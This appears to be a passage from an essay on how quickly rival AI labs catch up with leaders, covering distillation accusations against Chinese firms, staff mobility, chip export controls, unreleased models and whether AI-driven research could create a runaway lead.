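DeepSeek then published its method and let anyone download the model. It also used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, so the knowledge passed from one company to several others within days. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, which is surely an exaggeration. But it also claims that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic.

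Followers also seem to need less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months after GPT-5 and scored only about 2 points lower. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. But we would expect followers to need less computing power if imitation is cheaper than invention, as Mansfield found for other products.

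Some knowledge spreads when people change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and most American laboratories are in California, where employers generally can't stop staff from leaving for a competitor. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals, some for very large sums. Less than a year later, its Muse Spark model was close to the best models on Epoch AI's index. Meta also spent heavily on computing, so nobody can say how much the new staff contributed.

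Copying doesn't fully explain Chinese progress either. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that the simplest explanation for how Z.ai could match much larger American efforts is that the company is very good at its work. Its founders' group at Tsinghua University released the first GLM model in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Z.ai therefore had years to build what Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity, which a newcomer would lack.

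### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and both accuse Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A later report accused at least seven companies, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the report's figures for four of them.

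| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI linked related activity to more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people connected with Moonshot. Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation.

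The companies making these accusations compete with the accused, and outsiders have not been able to check the accusers' records. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report in China's state-run Global Times, quoted the expert Tian Feng as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to protect its monopoly. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic later named. He is right that distillation is common, and many companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

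We don't know how much distillation has helped. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, described in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. But distillation passes on only selected skills from the teacher model, and the student model's developer still needs a lot of computing power.

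Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If so, he believed that distillation gave an advantage, though we can't tell from this how large it was.

Distillation should mainly shorten a follower's lag. It can't take the follower past the leader by itself, because the student model learns from one that already exists. To overtake the leader, a company would have to add ideas of its own.

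A leader can make distillation harder. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had reduced the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anonymous sources claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published technical evidence for this claim, but it illustrates why one company's precautions may not be enough. If several companies have models of similar quality, distillers need only one with weak safeguards. A company far ahead of the others would be better protected, because distillers it shut out would have to use a weaker model.

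### What could widen the gap

Companies have become more secretive about their methods since 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without revealing its size or how it was trained. They also guard the reasoning their models produce, because another model can learn more from it than from the final answer. Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that leading companies would "go quiet". They have largely stopped explaining how they build their best models, but they still sell them, so competitors' lag has remained short.

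Controls on chips instead limit what followers can do with knowledge they already have. A company that knows how to train a model still can't do it without enough computing power, just as the Soviet Union could not build a bomb from Klaus Fuchs's information without uranium. On 16 November 2026 the United States said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times notes that distillation could undercut such controls, since it lets developers build on American computing that someone else has already paid for. Controls may also encourage China to develop its own chips, and their effect would then fade.

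AI that does AI research poses the larger risk of a runaway lead, because a company whose AIs took over work it had left to outsiders would itself produce a larger share of the advances it uses. Yudkowsky expected a single project to leave everyone else behind in this scenario.

If a runaway had already started on a large scale, we might expect the best models to be improving faster and faster. On Epoch AI's index, they have improved at a fairly steady rate since September 2024, although that is more than twice the rate for models that don't use reasoning. This is some evidence against a runaway so far. But points on an index are not a natural unit, and steady gains could hide an acceleration in something that matters more. AI may also have been speeding up research while the remaining problems became harder.

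Rivals can use the same tools. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop its own training systems and to research model design. A company that sells its best AI to anyone who pays speeds up other people's research as well as its own. Its advantage comes from what it keeps for itself, including unreleased models, larger computing budgets and staff who know how to use them. A company that wanted to turn AI research into a lasting lead would therefore have a strong reason to stop selling its best model, but it would need other funding to make up for the lost sales.

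### Models that outsiders can't see

All the measured lags compare models that developers have released or shown to testers. Epoch AI warns that closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons, so its estimate may understate the true gap. Axios reported in August 2026 that some American laboratories were slowing their releases because of security risks.

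Suppose a leader finishes a model in January, uses it privately and releases it in July. A follower finishes an equally good model in November and releases it immediately. The public sees a lag of four months, but the follower is really ten months behind. If the leader holds its models back for longer, the true lag grows while the public lag may stay the same.

Followers can also hold models back. Axios reported that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. If the follower in the example had finished its model in September and waited two months to release it, the true lag would be eight months. Public comparisons understate the leader's advantage only if the leader waits longer than its followers. That seems likely for the laboratories with the most dangerous capabilities, but it is hard to confirm.

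Keeping a model secret could help a project extend its lead, because rivals can't distil the model or learn from its announcement while the owner uses it for research. But a secret model brings in no revenue from customers, and its owner doesn't learn what millions of users would have done with it. A project funded entirely by one customer, such as a government, could keep its model secret for much longer than a company that has to compete for sales.

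Government testers such as AISI sometimes examine models before release, so they would be more likely than most outsiders to notice that one project had moved far ahead. But they can only test what a developer agrees to show them.
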